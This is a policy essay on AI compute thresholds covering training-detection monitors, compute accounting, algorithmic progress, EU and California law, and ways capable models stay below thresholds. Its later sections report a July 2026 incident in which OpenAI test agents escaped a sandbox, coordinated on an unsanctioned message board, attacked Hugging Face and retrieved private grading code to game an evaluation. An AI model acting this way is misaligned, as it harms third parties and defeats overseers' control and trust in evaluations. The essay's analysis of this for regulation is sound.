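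Those studies taught the software with examples of training. Kimpson instead taught it what permitted work looks like and had it flag everything else. A sensor clamped around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. On the test day, the chip switched between permitted inference and 188 short episodes of hidden training. The software detected every episode, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

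This is the strongest practical result so far, but it came from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, and the experiment did not include an operator who adapts to the detector. If the single false alarm reflected the typical rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on an accurate initial recording of permitted work. An operator who corrupted that recording could hide training without triggering an alarm, so inspectors would have to control how it was made.

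Even a perfect monitor of this kind would show only that training was taking place, not how many operations it took.

Cloud companies also have records of how long customers use rented chips, because they bill for that time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's total operations and report it twice a year to the US export-control bureau or to accredited auditors, with billing and usage records to support the figures. Reporting every six months is slow compared with the IAEA's deadlines, and a developer could finish a large training run between two reports.

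A customer could also divide a run among several cloud companies, so the companies would need to share information. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic that cloud companies could detect attempts to avoid regulation by splitting up work.

Most of these methods exist only as proposals or small experiments. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to run again.

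### Accounting for a whole company's compute

A company could instead account for everything its chips do, much as a nuclear plant accounts for all its material. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports on how AI companies divide their compute between research, customers and other uses. Independent auditors would have to check that the reported division was accurate and that the company had no hidden compute. The IAEA draws a similar distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one.

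*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the accounting in more detail, as part of a plan to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. For every job, a company would log the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or program that started it. For research jobs, it would also log the code and data. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours.

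Next, people and AI systems would sort the jobs by purpose. Work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research even if it also made them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that this distinction is hard to make. In their invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, while 7% is idle.

The company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with an estimate of their error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it classed as something other than capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen suggest reporting first through the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later through a channel with heavier penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

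This system would allow something close to a material balance. A company with a million H100s has 336 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If it logs 310 million hours of work and estimates that chips were idle for 20 million, the remaining 6 million hours are the equivalent of MUF. At 40% of peak speed, they would be enough for about 8.5 × 10^24 operations. An auditor would also need evidence that the idle chips were idle, such as power readings.

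Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. No company has tested the figure in practice. Larsen and Dean (2026) say on the blog of their organization, the AI Futures Project, that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, it has the same problem as a 1% error at a large plutonium plant. For the company with a million H100s, 6% of a year's compute is about 7.5 × 10^26 operations, more than seven times the American threshold. Auditors could still tell whether the company spent 20% or 60% of its compute on research, but they could not rule out a secret training run above 10^26 operations.

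## Revising the number as algorithms improve

Even if an auditor could confirm every operation in a training run, the threshold in the law might be out of date. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 can do much more than one trained with the same number in 2023, because developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Legislators who set a threshold therefore need to know roughly how fast methods are improving and have a plan for changing the number.

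### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Most discussions start from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Researchers had tested every model on at least one of the same few collections of text, so the scores were roughly comparable across the years. The dataset includes each model's publication date, number of parameters, number of training tokens and how well it predicted the test text.

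If two models have the same number of parameters and training tokens, but the newer one predicts better, the difference must come from better methods or better data. Such clean pairs are rare. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a scaling law to all the models at once, with the date as an extra ingredient:

L = A/(N × 2^(t/p))^a + B/(D × 2^(t/d))^b

This is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with two changes. It omits the floor E, which the data were too noisy to estimate reliably, and it multiplies N and D by factors that grow with t, the time since a base year. The constant p is the time better methods take to make each parameter twice as effective, and d is the same for each training token. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates of improvement add. If p were 24 months and d were 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

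"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That figure comes from the paper's preferred version of its formula. Of about 90 versions tested, the ten that predicted best give a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6. The estimates are uncertain partly because newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement came from methods and how much from scale.

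The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and better ways of using a finished model. But it includes improvements in data, because the formula cannot separate better text from better use of the same text.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient. Ho and colleagues warn that they saw no gain that large, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. They also found no compelling evidence that the newest methods would let a very small model match a very large one.

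### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern language model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times more efficient than a typical design from before 2017. When they included other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested themselves, such as better data, the figure rose to about 76.

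Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time. Transformers, which compare the tokens in a passage directly, have since replaced them. In these experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. The second large gain, a factor of 3.7, comes from the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that developers had been using too many parameters and too little data. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to about 3,360-fold.

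That is a gain of 2.1 times a year, or a halving time of about 11 months. The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a slightly different slope would change the result a lot. But the basic finding that the same improvement helps larger models more also fits the warning from Ho and colleagues.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single rate. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model each year with unchanged methods. Compared with an LSTM, the model's efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, because the gap widens with scale. But the model is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

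Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested recent progress more directly. They trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public collections of training text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times more efficient in six years, which means the compute needed halved every 13 months. They caution that careful selection of data may matter less for large models. They also think the main benefit of newer designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot show.

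Cunningham and colleagues use a formula to show how the benefit of better algorithms can depend on scale. Researchers usually assume that capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them. If A and T are both 10, C is 100 under either formula. If A then rises to 100, C rises to 1,000 under the usual formula but stays at 100 under the alternative until T grows.

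If something like the second formula is right, people with little compute gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, and a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and colleagues conclude. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern, that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because companies kept scaling up. Under a cap, researchers might look for methods that work at small scale instead, but nobody knows how many they would find.

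### Signs of faster progress in 2026

These studies use public data, which mostly stops in 2023 or comes from small models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published more recent data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

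Loss falls both when a company uses more compute and when it improves its methods. The loss figures alone cannot separate the two, so they do not show that the halving time has shrunk to a seventh of what it was. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research to one model in about March 2026 and followed it with larger runs. If so, the break in the trend would be a one-time catch-up.

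The measurement may also be imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, though he doubts that the acceleration is an artifact. He also notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but almost entirely through the later stages of training, so a regulator who tracked only pretraining would have seen very little progress.

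Companies could measure their own efficiency better than outsiders can, but the result would depend on how they measured it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, which suggests its methods became 3.3 times more efficient. If it instead tests the 2026 methods with 10^25 operations, it might find that the 2025 methods would need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times.

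A regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger needs a third figure, the number of operations it would take to match the 2025 model with 2026 methods. If the gains grow with scale, the saving in operations is probably a little less than 2.5-fold, because the matching run would be smaller than 10^25. Davidson guesses that the rumors of tenfold yearly gains come from the first method, which gives the highest number.

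### The drift formula

If the compute needed for a capability halves at a steady rate, then

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

where T0 is the compute needed at the start, t is the time since then and h is the halving time. Suppose a capability took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the first compute threshold appeared. December 2026 is 38 months later. With h at 8 months, that is 4.75 halvings, and the capability now takes about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The table repeats the calculation with slower and faster rates.

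| Halving time | Basis | Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | Slow end of the range in Ho and colleagues | 1.8 times | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 13.2 months | Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 times | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 11.2 months | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to larger models | 2.1 times | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.8 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
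| 4.5 months | Fast end of the range in Ho and colleagues | 6.3 times | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| 3.6 months | Rumored tenfold yearly gains | 10 times | 7 × 10^22 |

After three years, the answers differ by a factor of more than 200. At the slowest rate, the capability would still require more training compute than the EU's threshold. At the central rate, it would require less than the EU's threshold but not less than the limit in MIRI's proposed ban. At the two fastest rates, it would require less than either.

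The formula also assumes several things that are probably false. It treats h as constant, although progress may come in jumps. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace at several dates and found a clear one only around 2017, but they had too little data to rule out smaller changes. The formula applies the same rate to every capability, although loss is an average over all kinds of text. It ignores gains made after pretraining, and counting them would make the fall steeper. It also assumes that the savings are as large in small runs as in large ones. If they are smaller in small runs, the real fall would be shallower.

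The last assumption gives absurd results over long periods. With h at 8 months, the same capability would take 1.7 × 10^19 operations after fifteen years, which a single H100 could perform in about twelve hours. Nothing in the data supports such a forecast. Over two or three years, the formula is a reasonable guide only to the direction and rough size of the change.

### Whether to lower the threshold or raise it

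Algorithmic progress seems to call for a lower threshold, since a dangerous capability takes less compute to reach each year. This is part of MIRI's case for a low threshold, because its treaty would take one or two years to come into force. If h is 8 months, a run of 10^24 operations would by then match a run of between 2.8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 operations at the time of writing. The upper figure is more than the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B.

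MIRI also proposes to slow algorithmic progress itself. Its treaty would restrict research on algorithms, and inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only methods that existed before the treaty. If the restrictions worked, a given amount of compute would keep producing the same capability, and scaling laws might predict that capability reliably. MIRI admits that this involves two gambles. One is that 10^24 operations are too few to produce superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins. The other is that 10^22 operations, the level below which nobody would monitor training, are too few even with methods developed illegally later.

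Governments, however, have mostly faced pressure to raise the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a company whose largest run uses 10^24 operations would pass 10^25 in less than two years without gaining on the leaders. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported before a September 2025 meeting of the EU's AI Board that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, supported revising the number and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. Erben and colleagues also favor a higher number, 10^26.

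The newly covered models are at least as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind, though people who want to raise the threshold often call them harmless. With h at 8 months, a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 is about as good as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in October 2023, more than any developer had used at that time. The argument for leaving such models out is that people have had time to test and use similar ones. That experience is good evidence about dangers that would have shown up by now, but poor evidence about rare dangers or about a model with an unusual specialty.

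Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. If it is meant to stop a particular capability from spreading, it should fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve. A threshold meant to find the models most likely to do something new, so that experts can test them, should rise with the largest training runs. Starting from 10^26 in October 2023, a threshold that fell at the central rate would now be 3.7 × 10^24, while one that rose fourfold a year would be about 8 × 10^27, more than 2,000 times as high.

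No single threshold between those two figures would serve both purposes well. A threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, would now miss most models with the 2023 capability and cover many that are well behind the leaders. A law could instead use two thresholds, a rising one that triggers full testing and a falling one that triggers a lighter duty, such as registration or a single test for the capability in question. The falling threshold would eventually cover so many small developers that the burden of the duty would outweigh its benefits. By then, withholding the capability would no longer be realistic, and governments would have to rely on other defenses.

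The EU AI Act's wording fits a rising threshold because its test for systemic risk is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The case for raising the threshold depends on the Commission using its power to designate individual models below it. If the Commission rarely did so, a higher threshold would leave more models unexamined.

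### Effective compute

A law could also keep its threshold fixed but apply it to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficient the methods are relative to a base year. If methods in December 2026 are 27 times as efficient as in October 2023, a run of 3.7 × 10^24 operations counts as 10^26. Ho and colleagues apply this measure to the period from 2014 to 2023, when the compute in large training runs grew about a million-fold and efficiency about 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

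Effective compute is appealing for a threshold aimed at a fixed capability, because a developer with better methods would reach the threshold sooner. Anthropic used the measure in its first safety policy, in 2023, and promised new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. This worked as an internal rule because the company could choose its own baseline and could not be fined for a bad choice.

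A legal rule would need a shared baseline. The regulator would have to specify a set of 2023 methods and data, and each developer would have to use these to train a series of models, extrapolate to large scale and compare the results with its own model. In Davidson's example, the run of 3 × 10^25 operations counts as 10^26 in 2025 terms if the gain is 3.3-fold, but as 7.5 × 10^25 if it is 2.5-fold. The choice of method alone would decide whether the model reached a threshold of 10^26. The developer would know this and would be the only party with the data.

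Later stages of training add another difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason step by step was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A count of effective compute that left this out would miss one of the largest recent gains, but including it would require a test of capability, and the result would vary with the test.

A developer learns how efficient its new methods are only by training models with them. Small trial runs would give an early estimate, but improvements that matter only at large scale may look modest or even harmful in them. A threshold based on effective compute would therefore lose part of the main advantage of plain compute, which is that a developer can calculate it before training.

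In a simpler version, the regulator would publish one factor each year for all developers, much as tax authorities adjust income bands for inflation, and developers could plan ahead. But a common factor has the same effect as lowering the threshold for everyone, so it would not distinguish a company with secret, better methods from one that uses published ones. Pachocki would limit pretraining loss, which reflects better methods automatically, although Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees drawbacks in that too.

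### The effective kilogram

Since the early 1970s, nuclear safeguards have had a unit, the effective kilogram, that adjusts the quantity of material for its quality. Under the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements, a kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. So 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% counts as 4 effective kilograms (100 × 0.2²), and 100 kg enriched to 90% counts as 81. The second batch contains 4.5 times as much uranium-235 but counts as about 20 times as many effective kilograms. The weights of natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are multiplied by small fixed factors.

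The IAEA uses the effective kilogram to limit how much inspection a site must accept. A site that holds and processes no more than 5 effective kilograms a year gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the annual limit in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of the number of effective kilograms, subject to a minimum. A plant with 400 effective kilograms can have up to 600 inspector-days, and one with 1,600 can have up to 1,200.

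Effective compute is also a quantity multiplied by a factor for quality, but the factor behaves very differently. Enrichment is a property of the uranium, so an inspector can take a sample and two competent laboratories will get almost the same answer. The rule for turning enrichment into a weight is a convention, and it could have used a different power of the enrichment. It has not needed to change, because uranium enriched to 90% is as useful for a weapon now as it was in 1972.

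An algorithm's efficiency can't be determined from the model's weights. It has to be measured anew each time, and the result depends on the baseline, the scale and the test. A legislature could fix a convention here too, for example by declaring that methods improve by a factor of 2.8 each year. If the compute needed for the same performance actually halved every 4.5 months, instead of the 8 months this rate implies, the official figure would be wrong by a factor of 13 after 38 months. Regulators would have to keep measuring to check the convention, even though they had hoped it would spare them that work.

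### How the laws allow for revision

Executive Order 14110 told the US Commerce Department to define which models developers must report, and to update the definition regularly. The first legal threshold, 10^26, applied only until the department issued its definition. President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished, so the number that the states adopted was still the provisional one.

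California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. The department must consider technical developments and thresholds in federal law and international standards. It should also prefer definitions that developers can apply early and easily, and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria favor a plain count of operations over effective compute.

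The department can only recommend changes, so a new number needs a new law. If California changed its number, it would also no longer match New York's and Illinois's unless their legislatures followed. This makes small yearly adjustments unlikely, even if the review finds good reasons for them.

The EU gave its executive, the Commission, the power to revise the thresholds. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend them. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, describes this as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so that the thresholds reflect the state of the art. It does not specify whether the number should rise or fall, and it also allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators.

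Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, it falls by about 40% in six months, so the procedure can keep up if the Commission uses it regularly.

The Commission has been slow to use its power to revise the threshold, which is still 10^25. According to MLex, it planned to tell member states about an update at the AI Board meeting in September 2025, and preferred to keep the update separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), also writing for MLex, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one and many more models were about to cross the threshold.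 He saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable.

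## Testing the threshold against released models and incidents

Developers have released several generations of models since the first compute threshold appeared in October 2023. In July 2026, AI agents carried out the kind of attack that governments expected to learn about through safety laws. Regulators can now check which models and events the thresholds cover, although companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate most of the figures.

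### Models above the thresholds

By June 2025, Epoch AI, which keeps a widely used public count, had identified more than 30 models that it believed had taken over 10^25 operations to train, beginning with GPT-4. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. Far fewer had passed 10^26. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took between 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations. It projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

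The EU's threshold had therefore already caught more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want it to cover. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expect the number to keep rising quickly. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range.

They project developers' total training compute from past growth, divide it among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen in earlier years, and then count the models above each threshold.

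Suppose, for example, that developers use 2 × 10^27 operations for training in one year, with 60% going to four runs that average 3 × 10^26, 30% going to 20 runs that average 3 × 10^25, and the rest going to small models. If every run is four times as large the next year, a model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations takes 2 × 10^26 and crosses the American threshold. But the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest one stays the same.

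Kumar and Manning forecast the same pattern. Fixed thresholds would catch more models every year, while a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would catch 14 to 16 a year.

The forecast depends on developers continuing to divide their compute as they did in the past. If they put more into experiments or running models for customers, fewer models will cross the thresholds than forecast. A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that outsiders may also have overestimated how much compute the leading models use.

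### Claude models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum commenter backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less", and reports McCandlish's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

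The clarification matters because SB 53 also counts the compute used in those later stages. Without it, Anthropic's models might have appeared to fall below 10^26 operations only because the company had left those stages out of its count.

The statement covers only "most" of the released models. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable could have exceeded the threshold. Nesov thinks the models below 10^26 probably include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Anthropic may also have unreleased models above the threshold.

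It is also unclear how Anthropic treats the compute it uses to generate training data. A model trained with 8.1 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 if generating synthetic data added 25%, the share that Epoch AI estimated for Microsoft's phi-4.

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic as a company. The definition of a frontier developer on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. If Mythos or Fable used more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic must publish a safety framework. But the law's transparency reports apply to individual models. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a report summarizing a frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments before they release or modify it. A Claude model below 10^26 would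 not need one, although Anthropic publishes similar reports voluntarily.

A company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the law, however capable the models were. That conflicts with the law's instructions for revising the definition, which say it should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

The state is reviewing the definition, but the California Department of Technology closed public comments on June 1, 2026, before the attack in July and McCandlish's statement in December. The department can still consider newer evidence in the recommendations it must send the legislature by January 1, 2027.

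An earlier draft of SB 53 would have allowed a faster response because it let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Amendments in 2025 replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the department, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The amendments also excluded models below the compute threshold.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has probably done better here. A model that used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations might have used 3 × 10^25, which is still three times the EU's threshold. McCandlish's statement therefore does not show that any leading Claude model was below 10^25.

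### Errors in outside estimates

Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain. That figure fits a model with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter (78 trillion tokens in total), since 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion is about 3 × 10^26. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

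Both versions are plausible, and both rest partly on the price Anthropic charges for the model. Nesov uses that price to estimate the cost of running the model, and uses the cost to estimate the model's size. An error in the assumed chip efficiency or in Anthropic's assumed profit margin would therefore affect the estimate of training compute.

A regulator that relied on such estimates would have put the Opus 4 models on the wrong side of the American threshold. The error is about fourfold, much larger than the 30% the European Commission allows in a developer's own count. Public tallies of models above 10^26 may contain similar errors, because often only the same kind of evidence is available. Tallies for 10^25 are more reliable, since most leading models are well above it.

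backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for treaties that depend on finding large training runs. If a leading model takes less compute than expected, a hidden data center can train one with fewer chips or in less time. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, draws the conclusion that a pause in AI development could not last as long as its designers hoped.

Nesov is less sure, because the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov estimates that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods that became available later in 2026 cut the requirement by a factor of three. A secret project would still need about 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. These are guesses about one company's models, so they can't settle how long a treaty would hold, but they show how much the answer depends on figures that companies keep private.

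### How a capable model stays below the threshold

Better algorithms are one reason a leading model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Four other techniques either move computation out of the final training run or make that computation more productive.

Distillation can produce a model below the American threshold from one above it. Suppose a company trains a teacher with a trillion active parameters, using 3 × 10^26 operations, and keeps it for internal use. It then trains a student with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Running the teacher over the same tokens takes another 4 × 10^25. The student's total is 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, although training the teacher took three times the threshold.

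In this case, the company is still covered because it trained the teacher. If a different company trained the student on answers bought from the teacher's owner, that company might have no duties. Nesov speculates that Anthropic distilled Opus 4.8 partly from the larger Mythos 5.

Reinforcement learning can also let a smaller model outperform a larger one. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger pretraining run.

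This effect may not last. Developers initially used very little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it many times over without raising the total much. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the total, each further increase will add much more to the compute counted toward the threshold. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next major model to use more training compute again.

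Synthetic data helps because a model can learn more per token from clear, well-chosen text than from ordinary web pages. Microsoft's phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, much of it written by other models. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, and adding Epoch AI's 25% for generating the data brings the total to just over 10^24. Microsoft reported that phi-4 nevertheless beat GPT-4o, which had written part of phi-4's training data, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

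phi-4 was much weaker than GPT-4o at recalling facts, however. Its designers had concentrated on reasoning, and a model of that size has less room to store knowledge. A threshold meant to catch broadly capable models could reasonably leave it out. One meant to catch models that are good at a particular kind of scientific reasoning could not.

Finally, a developer can use more compute when the model runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that a developer could match a language model's performance with about a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could then match one trained with 3 × 10^26.

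Few companies would choose this for a product with millions of users, because the extra cost applies to every answer. It makes more sense for a model that a company uses internally on a few valuable problems, such as AI research or finding software flaws. Outsiders know least about internal models, so a training-compute threshold is most likely to miss something there.

### The Hugging Face break-in

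In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated computer environment), reached the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

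Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, writes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and the company revealed it voluntarily. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

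That "reporting threshold" is different from the compute threshold. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law defines four kinds of incident, which the table compares with the attack.

| Incident that a developer must report | The Hugging Face break-in |
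|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No: the agents attacked another company, and nobody was reported hurt |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | No: the damage was far below the law's figures |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
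| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior | Open to argument |

The harm thresholds for catastrophic risk are high. The National Law Review gives them as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

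The fourth kind is the only one that might have applied. OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at hacking, not trying to provoke deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their behavior materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A message board that OpenAI had not authorized is some evidence of deception, but much weaker evidence that the risk rose materially.

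The compute threshold could also have excluded the case, because all four kinds of incident involve a frontier model. OpenAI does not usually publish its training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two models had passed 10^26 operations. But the definition of an incident probably excluded the case by itself, because the attack would not have met any of the first three conditions even if each model had been trained with 10^27 operations.

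A comparison with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, supports this reading. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, combined with a minimum training cost, but defined incidents more broadly. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original.

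The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2026 that California had since sued OpenAI under other law, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can punish a company after an attack, but only if the state finds out about it. California found out about this one because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### The changes that OpenAI and the state proposed

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. Constantin does not list a lower compute threshold among OpenAI's requests.

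OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose that organization's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would fit, but an attack on OpenAI's own systems might not. OpenAI says that on July 19 five of its agents ran commands on its research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. The proposed cybersecurity rules might help prevent such an event, but the company would not necessarily have to report it.

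In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state will have to decide how to sort the reports, because a broader definition would bring in many minor ones.

The state published its own review on November 18. Newsom had asked four outside experts to advise on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations:

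- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies.
- Independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting their models down.
- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It should also be able to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

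Wider incident reporting would address the most likely reason the Hugging Face case fell outside the law. Testing during training would help with unreleased models, a problem OpenAI had also raised. If the baseline standards really applied to every AI company, a developer could no longer avoid all duties by staying below 10^26.

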